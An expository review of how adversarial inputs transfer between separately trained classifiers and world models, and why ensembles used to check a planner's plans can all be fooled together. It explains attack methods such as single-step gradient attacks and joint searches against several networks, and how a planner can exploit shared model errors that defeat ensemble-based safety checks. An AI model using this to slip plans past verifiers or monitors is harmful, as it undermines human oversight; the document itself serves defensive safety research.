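# Transfer of adversarial inputs between independently trained models, and what it implies for ensembles of world models

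## World models, planners and errors that several models share

An adversarial example is an input, found by optimization, that a machine-learning model gets wrong. Many of these inputs also cause errors in models trained separately, from different starting weights or even with a different architecture. Researchers call this effect transfer, and much of what they know about it comes from image classifiers. Transfer also matters for planning. An AI system that plans with a world model, a learned model of its surroundings, searches many possible courses of action for the one with the best predicted outcome, and the search can find a plan whose predicted outcome is wrong. A common precaution is to train several models and distrust any plan on which their predictions differ, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Evidence on how much the mistakes of separately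 trained models differ comes from classifiers, reward models, motion forecasters and world models themselves.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce in their review of the field. The image classifier GoogLeNet labels the original photograph correctly. After the addition of a pattern too faint for a person to notice, the same network labels it a gibbon, with high confidence. The method behind the pattern needs a single step. Write $L(x, y)$ for the classifier's loss, a measure of how far its output for image $x$ lies from the correct label $y$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel makes the output worse, and the attack moves every pixel a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

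$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Here, an adversarial input is any input that an optimization found and that the model gets wrong. Wiyatno and colleagues also require that the input still resemble a valid one to a human, which is too narrow for planning because a plan need not start from a correct original. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows an input of the broader kind, a mosaic of colored blocks that looks nothing like an animal but that a classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

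An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model under attack, including its architecture and weights. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer.

### World models and planners

A world model predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists three properties that distinguish world models from ordinary predictors, and a planner relies on two of them at every step of its search. First, the forecast depends on the action, so the model can predict what would follow a left turn or a right turn. Second, the model can repeatedly use its own prediction as the next starting point, which produces a forecast many steps long, called a rollout. The survey adds that a world model is an imperfect simulator, because it loses information when it compresses experience into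 something simple enough to run forward.

Many recent world models predict lists of numbers, called latent states, instead of images. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an encoder turns the camera image into a latent state, and a predictor computes the next latent state from the recent states and actions. The encoder also turns a user-supplied picture of the goal into a latent state. Candidate plans are ranked only by the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal state, with the smallest distance ranked best.

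A planner is the algorithm that searches for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome. The one that recurs most in this literature is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It keeps a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over action sequences $a = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$, where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead, and it repeats four steps, which *Bilinear World Models* (2026) sets out with their equations:

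1. Draw $N$ action sequences from the distribution.
2. Roll each one out in the world model and compute its cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_H(a) - z^* \rVert^2$, where $z_H(a)$ is the final predicted latent state and $z^*$ the latent state of the goal.
3. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elite set.
4. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elite set, so that the next round samples close to what has just scored well.

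In the released planners that Tian and colleagues studied, $N$ is 300, $K$ is 30 and the loop runs 30 times. One search therefore scores 9,000 candidates, each 25 actions long, and returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan. CEM needs no derivatives from the world model, only its predictions for the actions in each candidate.

This kind of planning closely resembles the attack on the panda. In the comparison Tian and colleagues draw, the actions correspond to the image, the goal to the wanted class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. A candidate can enter the elite set because it is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that a violent push lands a cube exactly on its target, and two of the first 300 samples contain such a push. Both have a predicted cost near zero, so both become elites and shift the distribution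 toward them, and the next 300 samples contain more violent pushes. After a few rounds, nearly every sample may contain one. This is model exploitation, in which the planner chooses actions because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for them. A plan that the model predicts will succeed is adversarial if it fails when executed. Tian and colleagues call a plan genuine if executing it reaches the goal, and they found that longer searches can turn genuine plans into adversarial ones.

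Most systems reduce the problem by replanning. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) describes a planner that searches for a whole sequence of actions, executes only the first, discards the rest, and starts a new search from the resulting state. Some systems execute more of the sequence before searching again. Each new search starts from a fresh observation instead of a prediction, so errors have less time to accumulate. In Tian and colleagues' tests with a world model called LeWM, success rose from 0.64 to 0.70 on a task with a cube and from 0.77 to 0.85 on a task with two rooms when the agent planned twice per episode instead of once. Replanning cannot help where the first action does irreversible damage, or where the model makes the same mistake again from the new position. An episode also counts as a success if the agent recovers from a bad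 plan, so a high success rate with replanning gives little information about how often a single search goes wrong.

### Why the errors matter for safety

Some proposals for AI safety would use a world model to judge whether a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative guarantees that rest on three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, or bounds the probability, that the system's behavior meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is about 0.90 for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and 100 steps. But $\varepsilon$ has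 to hold on the steps the system actually takes, and a planner that selects for predicted success may steer toward situations in which the model errs. They rank a trained black-box simulator just one level above having no world model, and they want the verifier to account for the model's uncertainty. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at the British research agency ARIA, first set out to show that powerful AI could work behind verified "gatekeepers" of this sort. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and focuses on tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that guarantees from checking plans in other fields, such as robotics, also hold only relative to the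 specification and the model of the system.

### Ensembles and three ways to score a plan

The simplest way to estimate a learned world model's uncertainty is to train it several times and form an ensemble. An ensemble is a set of models for the same task whose predictions an algorithm combines, and its members must differ in some way. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five world models, each on its own random resample of the recorded data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. These five used identical data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

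Let $r_j(a)$ be the value that member $j$ of an ensemble of $J$ models predicts for plan $a$, with higher values better. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the $J$ numbers into one score, and all three carry over to plans:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j, \qquad S_{\text{worst}} = \min_j r_j, \qquad S_{\text{penalized}} = S_{\text{mean}} - \lambda D.$$

Here $D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (r_j - S_{\text{mean}})^2$ is the disagreement, or variance, among the members' predictions, and $\lambda$ is its weight. As Coste and colleagues point out, the mean gives little protection, since one member that badly overestimates a plan can raise the average. The worst-case rule prevents overestimation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the plan. The penalty lowers the scores of plans on which the members disagree.

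*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal of the worst-case rule with the example of a committee. Every member has a theory of the world that fits the data equally well, and one unidentified member has the correct theory. A vote can go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts can't be lower than the true one, because the correct member's prediction is among those compared. The paper's actual method also weighs each theory by its plausibility given the data, and looks for the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm. Its bounds depend on the true theory having some prior weight. There is no such guarantee for five neural networks trained on the same recordings, which may all be wrong about the same plan in the same direction.

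### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give this worry an exact form. They write about language models that grade answers, but the algebra applies to any ensemble that predicts a number. Let $q$ be the true value of a plan, so that member $j$ predicts $r_j = q + e_j$ with error $e_j$. Split the error in two:

$$e_j = c + u_j.$$

The shared error $c$ is the same in every member, and the individual error $u_j$ is specific to member $j$. One natural way to define $c$ is as the average error of all the models that the same training recipe could produce. What counts as shared then depends on the recipe, so if the members come from more varied data or architectures, some of the shared error becomes individual error.

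Now put the split into the formula for disagreement. The average prediction is $q + c + \bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the individual errors. Subtract it from one member's prediction, and both $q$ and $c$ drop out:

$$r_j - S_{\text{mean}} = (q + c + u_j) - (q + c + \bar{u}) = u_j - \bar{u}.$$

So $D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (u_j - \bar{u})^2$. The shared error can be zero or enormous and the disagreement does not change.

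An example with three models shows how shared and individual errors affect a planner. Plan A is truly worth 10, and the models predict 11, 9 and 10, with a shared error of 0 and individual errors of 1, −1 and 0. Plan B is worth only 2, but the models predict 14, 14 and 13, which fits a shared error of 12 and individual errors of 0, 0 and −1. Plan C is also worth 2, but only one model is badly wrong about it. The scores below use $\lambda = 1$.

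| Plan | True value | Predictions | Disagreement | Mean | Worst | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11, 9, 10 | 0.67 | 10.00 | 9 | 9.33 |
| B | 2 | 14, 14, 13 | 0.22 | 13.67 | 13 | 13.44 |
| C | 2 | 30, 3, 1 | 174.89 | 11.33 | 1 | −163.56 |

The mean ranks C above A, while the two cautious rules, the worst-case rule and the penalty, correctly rank A above C. But all three rules rank B above A, so the planner loses 8 units of real value. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ widens B's lead, because the models' predictions happen to be closer together for B than for A.

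No other formula for combining the three numbers would solve the planner's problem. If plan B had truly been worth 14, the models could still have predicted 14, 14 and 13, with a shared error of zero. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the predictions unchanged. The members' outputs therefore cannot reveal the shared error without an outside source of truth, such as the result of executing the plan, or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

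A larger ensemble does not help much either. If $c$ and the $u_j$ average to zero over the candidates and are independent of one another, and if the individual errors all have the same variance, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the error of the ensemble's mean prediction. With both variances equal to 1, five members bring the variance of that error down from 2 to 1.2, and a hundred members bring it to 1.01. It never falls below 1. These figures describe a typical candidate, moreover, and a planner does not pick a typical candidate. It picks the one with the highest score, so a wider search tends to find a larger shared error.

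### Transfer and joint search

Transfer experiments are relevant to estimating the size of the shared error, but they measure something different from what matters when a planner uses an ensemble.

In a transfer experiment, the attacker optimizes an input against one model, the surrogate, and then tests it on another, the target. Under the strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker knows everything about the surrogate but does not query the target while making the input. If the target also errs, the two models share a weakness that the attacker found without searching for it in the target. A joint search instead optimizes one input against all the models at once. It can discard every candidate that fools only three of five models and continue until it finds one that fools all five.

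A planner with an ensemble searches against all of its models at once. In the method of Chua and colleagues, CEM proposes action sequences, and the algorithm uses members of the ensemble to simulate 20 trajectories for each sequence, then scores the sequence by their average reward. All five models help decide which sequences survive, so none is left as an independent check. Nobody intends an attack, and the only pressure on the models comes from selecting high-scoring sequences.

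Some experiments on images involve both joint search and transfer. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) optimizes images against two classifiers together by averaging their outputs, then measures how often the images fool other classifiers not used in the optimization. The joint search is the closer analogue to what a planner does. The transfer test corresponds to checking a plan, only once it is finished, with a world model that the designers withheld from the planner.

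A planner can find a plan that fools two world models even when plans that fool one rarely fool the other. Suppose each model badly overrates one candidate plan in a hundred, independently of the other. Only one in a hundred plans that exploit the first model then fools the second, so transfer looks negligible. Yet one candidate in 10,000 fools both, and 9,000 random candidates, as many as CEM scores in Tian and colleagues' setting, have a better than even chance of including one. CEM should do better than random sampling, since each round moves toward plans that scored well before. Five independent models would be much safer, because only one candidate in ten billion would fool all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication when they observe that two redundant components, each with a failure rate of at most $1/n$, fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$ if their failures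 are independent. They mention an ensemble of models that screens for malicious inputs as a possible use. If all five models instead overrate the same one plan in a hundred, they provide no more protection than a single model.

If a second classifier also mislabels the altered panda, but as a teapot, comparing the two outputs would expose the error. Targeted transfer, in which the second model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted, is the better guide to planning, because an adversarial plan passes the cautious scoring rules only if every member predicts a good outcome for it. The members can predict different futures and still agree on the score. For example, one may predict that the robot slides the cube to the target and another that it lifts the cube there. Comparing the predicted states, rather than only the scores, could catch such a case.

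Frequent transfer is therefore stronger evidence that an ensemble can be fooled than rare transfer is that it can't. If inputs optimized against one model regularly produce the same wrong answer in another, inputs that fool both are common, and a joint search should find one easily. If they seldom do, a joint search may still succeed, because it looks specifically for the rare inputs that fool every member. Only an experiment that searches against the whole ensemble can show whether such an input exists.

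## Adversarial images tested on separately trained classifiers

Researchers first measured transfer on images of handwritten digits. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained six small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel digit images. Three were linear classifiers, two were neural networks with two hidden layers, and the sixth used features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For each classifier, they searched for the smallest changes that would make it misclassify every image, then tested the altered images on the other five. Of the images that fooled the larger neural network, 20.3% also fooled the smaller one, while 6.6% transferred in the opposite direction. Random noise of a larger average size fooled neither network.

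All six classifiers had learned from the same images, so the overlap might have come from the data. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained two networks of the same design, one on each half. Of the altered images that fooled the first network, 5.9% fooled the second, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. But these alterations were the smallest that worked, so each image lay just past the point where the first network's answer changed. When the researchers enlarged the same alterations from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the second network misread 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A third network, with different layer sizes but trained on the same half of the data as the first, misread 98%. Planning with CEM is closer to the enlarged test, because CEM keeps searching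 after it finds a plan with an acceptable predicted cost.

Neural networks might share errors simply because they have a similar structure. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore compared five learning algorithms on the same digit dataset: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbors, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. Papernot and colleagues trained five models with each algorithm, each on a different set of 10,000 images. More than 94% of the adversarial images transferred between two logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between two neural networks.

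In a further test, Papernot and colleagues trained one model per algorithm on all of the training data, and images also transferred from one algorithm to another. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images made against a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the most robust, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the model used to make the images. They also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Images made against a logistic regression trained on the answers to 800 queries had error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's.

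They also combined their five very different models into an ensemble that classified images by vote. The vote was wrong on 44.14% of the images made to fool only the logistic regression. A vote can be wrong only if at least two models choose the same wrong digit or all five choose different digits. So in most of these cases, the attack on the logistic regression probably led at least one other model to the same wrong digit.

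### Copies of one network and networks of other designs

Members of an ensemble usually share a design, and the reward models of Coste and colleagues differed only in their random seed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) similarly trained two copies of the Inception v3 classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They attacked 1,000 photographs in three ways, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The first attack was the single step that changed the panda's label to gibbon. The second repeated that step many times at a smaller size. The third also took many small steps, but toward the label the network gave the lowest probability.

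| Attack | Error rate of the attacked copy | Successful images that also fooled the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 65–66% | 56–58% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 78–79% | 41–46% |
| Many steps toward the least likely label | 99–100% | 13–15% |

The better an attack fooled its source model, the worse it transferred. Even the 13 to 15% overstates transfer, because it counts any wrong label, not only the one the attack aimed at, and includes photographs that the other copy would have mislabeled unaltered. Inception v3 gets about 22% of ordinary photographs wrong. Changing the architecture made less difference than one might expect. Of the images that fooled the first copy, 47%, 33% and 9% respectively also fooled Inception v4, a larger network of a newer design.

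As a possible explanation, Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps overfit by exploiting details of the one network whose weights they use. If world models behave similarly, a model withheld from the search should catch many of the bad plans that a long search against another model produces.

Ten years later, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern, along with evidence of exceptions, in a benchmark titled *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made adversarial images against a network called ResNet-50 and tested them on others, with the same limit of about 16 per pixel. Replacing one large step with ten small ones raised the error rate of ResNet-50 from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered the error rate of another network, VGG-16, from 54.6% to 36.5%. However, GRA, a later attack that also uses derivatives, produced error rates of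 97.5% on ResNet-50 and 84.6% on VGG-16. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and differs more from ResNet-50 than VGG-16 does, the error rate was 7.5% with the ten small steps and 46.3% with GRA. Since the networks were the same throughout, a low transfer rate may reflect the attack more than differences between the models.

Most of these attacks need derivatives, which CEM does not use. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the network's outputs. The attack covers small parts of an image, nominally at most 2% of its area, and may query the network up to 10,000 times, close to the 9,000 candidates that CEM scores in Tian and colleagues' setting. Its images transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and less well between convolutional networks and transformers. This shows that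 transfer does not depend on access to derivatives.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the largest early comparison of designs. It covers 18 ImageNet networks from seven families and tests all 306 ordered pairs. With a many-step attack, transfer was close to 100% between networks of the same family that differed in depth, such as two ResNets. Transfer between families was often much lower, although images made against the two VGG networks transferred well to all the others. An ensemble whose members share a design may therefore share more errors than a mixed one.

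Transfer was sometimes asymmetric. Su and colleagues found that images made against VGG-16 were highly transferable to Inception-v2, but images made against Inception-v2 transferred much less well to VGG-16. Yet the set of altered images that fool both networks doesn't depend on which one is attacked. That set must contain many images, because the attack on VGG-16 regularly finds them, even though the attack on Inception-v2 mostly produces images outside it. Someone who had measured only transfer from Inception-v2 to VGG-16 would have concluded that the two networks share few errors.

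### The same mistake or a different one

Almost all of these rates count any wrong label as a success, which is too coarse a measure for a planner. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) uses a finer count. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until one network labels it a dog. A second network may still label it "cat", which Waseda and colleagues call unfooled, or it may make a different mistake ("frog") or the same mistake ("dog"). Only the same mistake corresponds to a plan that every model mispredicts in the same way.

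*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) took adversarial digits made against a deep network and tested them on two much simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain learned points. Of the digits that fooled the deep network, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 54.6% and the RBF network on 16.0%. The RBF network was fooled much less often than the linear classifier. Among the digits that both the deep network and the simpler model got wrong, the linear classifier gave the deep network's answer on 84.6% and the RBF network on 54.3%. A random choice among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time.

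Waseda and colleagues repeated the comparison on three collections of small pictures, each with ten classes. They used only pictures that all the networks classified correctly, which excluded the ordinary errors that are mixed into some other counts. In their main experiments, most images that fooled a second network caused the same mistake as in the first. Across pairs of networks, the share of images that fooled the second network correlated above 0.99 with the share that caused the same mistake. However, some images always caused different mistakes. On one of the collections, this happened with about 20% of the images from a targeted single-step attack, even though the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger alterations increased the number of same mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

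With only ten classes, two networks are more likely to give the same wrong label by chance, so a test with 1,000 classes is more informative. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial images against VGG-16 and compared the labels that five ImageNet networks gave them. When two networks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. If wrong labels were random, they would agree about 0.1% of the time.

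But wrong labels are far from random, even when networks share no strange weakness. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined 289,244 adversarial images that had transferred between seven networks. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was among the network's top five labels for the unaltered photograph. ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and their relatives, and 84.6% of the adversarial images made from photographs in these classes were given another label from the same group. Two networks that both mistake one breed of terrier for a similar breed may share only a sensible ranking of breeds.

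This makes same-mistake rates weaker evidence about planning. Mistaking one terrier breed for another is like predicting that a cube will stop a centimeter from where it does. The errors that ruin plans are larger, and they all favor the goal, because the search keeps only plans that are predicted to reach it. The closest equivalent with images is a targeted attack toward a label unrelated to the photograph.

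### Targeted transfer and joint search

Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and chose by hand, for each one, a target label with a very different meaning. When they altered the images to attack a single network, that network assigned the target label every time. Each of the other four networks assigned it to between zero and four of these 100 images. Untargeted attacks of the same size fooled the other networks in 61 to 95% of cases, and random noise of that size caused errors in 14 to 33%.

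They then optimized images against four networks at once and tested them on the fifth. The method maximizes the average probability that the four networks assign to the target label, much as a planner can maximize the mean score across an ensemble.

| Network tested | Untargeted, made against one other network | Untargeted, made against the four others | Targeted, made against one other network | Targeted, made against the four others |
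|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The targeted rate rose because the images had to fool four networks, which favors errors that many networks share. These images also contained somewhat larger alterations, but when Liu and colleagues let single-network attacks make alterations of the same size, the targeted rate stayed between 0 and 5%. The images transferred most easily to the ResNets, probably because two other ResNets were always among the four networks attacked. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relatives there. In an ensemble of world models that differ only in their seeds, all the members are close relatives.

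The images also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image classification system about which the researchers knew almost nothing. Clarifai had its own training data, models and set of labels. The researchers judged its labels to be close to the target for 18% of the targeted images made against four networks, and for 2% of those made against VGG-16 alone.

The joint search did not always succeed on the four networks it attacked. Each of them gave the target label to between 63% and 99% of the images. Liu and colleagues note that their objective did not require success on any individual network, so high confidence in the target label from three networks could make up for low confidence from the fourth. The worst-case rule would have rejected some of these images, but a search that optimizes the worst case from the start would focus on the network that is hardest to fool.

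The single-network rates of 0 to 4% date from 2016. Su and colleagues tested 18 networks and also found targeted transfer well below untargeted, even though they counted a success whenever the target was among the second network's five most probable labels. Waseda and colleagues recount that later attacks did better by keeping the optimization from overfitting to one image or one network, but in 2021 Ozbulak and colleagues still described targeted transfer on ImageNet as far rarer than untargeted. The 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues allows 300 steps for a targeted attack and 10 for an untargeted one, which suggests that targeted attacks are still harder to transfer. The 2016 rates probably understate what targeted attacks can do today, since better methods more than doubled the untargeted rate between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

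Images made to fool two networks together can cause the same mistake in a third network more often than images made to fool one. Waseda and colleagues made targeted adversarial images from 5,000 small pictures, first against a ResNet-18 alone and then against the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tested both sets on a VGG-16. When they attacked the ResNet-18 alone, 4,586 images fooled it, and 9% of these caused the same mistake in the VGG-16. When they attacked both networks, only 3,012 images fooled the ResNet-18 within the ten steps allowed, but 28% of these caused the same mistake in the VGG-16. The share that caused a different mistake rose only from 5% to 7%.

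On a very simple task, attacking all the models jointly may add almost nothing to attacking one, because transfer is already nearly complete. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, varying only the random seed, and combined their outputs. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% under a single-step attack on the whole ensemble and 87.9% on images made against just one network, so the other eleven corrected very little.

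On harder tasks the difference between transfer and joint search can be very large. Waseda and colleagues chose two labels at random for each picture, one for each of two networks, and searched for an altered picture that would produce both answers at once. If $L_i(x', t_i)$ measures how far network $i$ is from giving its chosen label $t_i$ to the altered picture $x'$, the search solves

$$\min_{x'} \; L_1(x', t_1) + L_2(x', t_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

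where $x$ is the original picture and $\varepsilon$ the largest alteration allowed. With a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, this succeeded on more than 90% of the pictures. For the same two architectures and the same size of alteration, only 9% of the successful targeted images had transferred from one network to the other. The joint search took 100 steps instead of 10, which accounts for some of the difference. Most of it probably comes from access to both networks.

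An attacker should find it even easier to make both networks give the same wrong answer, because separately trained networks already tend to make the same mistakes. Two such classifiers would then offer little protection against a search that uses both, even though targeted images seldom transfer between them. A planner may not have the same freedom, because the attack can adjust the 3,072 numbers in each of these small pictures almost independently, while a sequence of 25 actions usually has far fewer numbers to adjust.

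## Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

Transfer rates measure how often two networks fail on the same image but do not explain why. The reason matters for ensembles because it determines which differences between members would make their errors differ. If networks share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns from the same data, training another copy from new random weights will do little to make their errors differ, but it may be enough if each network's faults are mostly its own.

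### Directions that fool two networks

A small change to a digit image is a direction in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. The more of these directions fool a network, the more likely it is that some of them also fool another network. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of such directions by finding, for each image, as many mutually perpendicular changes as they could that had length at most $\varepsilon$ and raised the network's loss by at least $\gamma$.

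Close to the image, an alteration raises the loss by roughly its length times the length of the gradient $g$ (the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the pixels) times the cosine of the angle between the two. An alteration of full length therefore needs a cosine of at least $\alpha = \gamma / (\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert)$. The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, which limits the number of directions to

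$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,$$

or to the number of pixels if that is smaller. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a set of this size always exists. If a cosine of 0.15 is enough, for example, there are 44 such directions. Because the calculation treats the loss as a straight line, they then tested each direction on the actual network.

A search on one of two small, fully connected networks trained on MNIST found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled that network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. Random alterations within the space that the directions span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. The shared errors therefore fill a region, which a planner that samples candidates can find more easily than isolated points. The size of this region depends heavily on the networks. With two convolutional networks, an average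 of 15.18 directions fooled the first, and only 2.24 of these also fooled the second.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move before each model changes its answer. One neural network's answer changed after an average distance of 1.64 in the direction of an attack on it, and a second network's answer changed within about 0.32 of the same point. The attacks had length 5, so they usually passed both points. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw far more transfer after enlarging their alterations. For most pairs of models, the answers also changed at nearby points in random directions and in the direction of a real image from another class. The shared weaknesses were therefore part of an overall similarity between the functions the models had learned.

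### A condition under which transfer must occur

For simple models, properties of the data can make transfer unavoidable. Tramèr and colleagues considered two-class classifiers that convert an image $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and then apply a linear rule to the features. Their attack shifts each image in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other, without using any model.

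Whether the shift fools a classifier depends on what it does to the features. Let $m$ be half the difference between the two classes' average features, and split the change in the features into a part $s\,m$ along that difference and a part $t\,m^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, where $m^{\perp}$ has the same length as $m$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between $m$ and the weights of the linear rule, and let $y$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The shift fools the classifier on at least some images if $\rho$ is well above the classifier's error rate and

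$$\mathbb{E}[-y\,s] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\,|t|.$$

The features must move far enough toward the other class without moving too far sideways. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the movement toward the other class, in units of $m$, must be at least 1 plus the average sideways movement.

They tested this on images of 3s and 7s. The shift reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%, and of a deep network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network, the only one of the four that did not meet the condition, still fell from 99.9% to 76%. For this task, any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model must share some adversarial examples, however they are trained.

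A small change to the same data stopped adversarial examples from transferring. Tramèr and colleagues gave two pixels in the center of each image opposite signs if it showed a 3 and the same sign if it showed a 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels to identify the digit. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, ordinary attacks still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker could still fool both by making both alterations to the same image, so an ensemble of the two would have looked safe in a transfer test but failed against a search for inputs that fool both models at once.

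### Patterns in the data that people cannot see

The two special pixels are an artificial example of a clue that predicts the label but is easy to tamper with. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs are full of such clues. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

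$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it predict labels, including faint textures that no person would notice. Such a feature is non-robust if a small alteration to the input can reverse its correlation with the label. If two networks learn the same non-robust feature, an alteration that reverses it will fool both.

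Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the pictures.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture, and alter the picture slightly until the network gives it that label. A picture of a dog might now count as a cat for the network while still looking like a dog to a person.
3. Replace the correct label with the new one.
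4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabeled to a person. But when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. This suggests that the alterations exploited more than quirks of the first network, because the second network should have learned nothing about real cats from those quirks alone.

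Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that some of this success may come from faint traces of features that people recognize, which an attack can also add. Goh attributed at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. A second version of the experiment avoids the problem by giving every class the next label in a fixed order, so that all altered dogs, for instance, carry the same wrong label. Features that people recognize then point to the wrong answer and should lower the test score. The new network still reached 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and obtained 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

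To connect this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the pictures with shifted labels. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures. Five architectures are a small sample, and some may simply resemble the original network more in every respect. Still, one would expect this result if transfer comes from features that both networks have learned.

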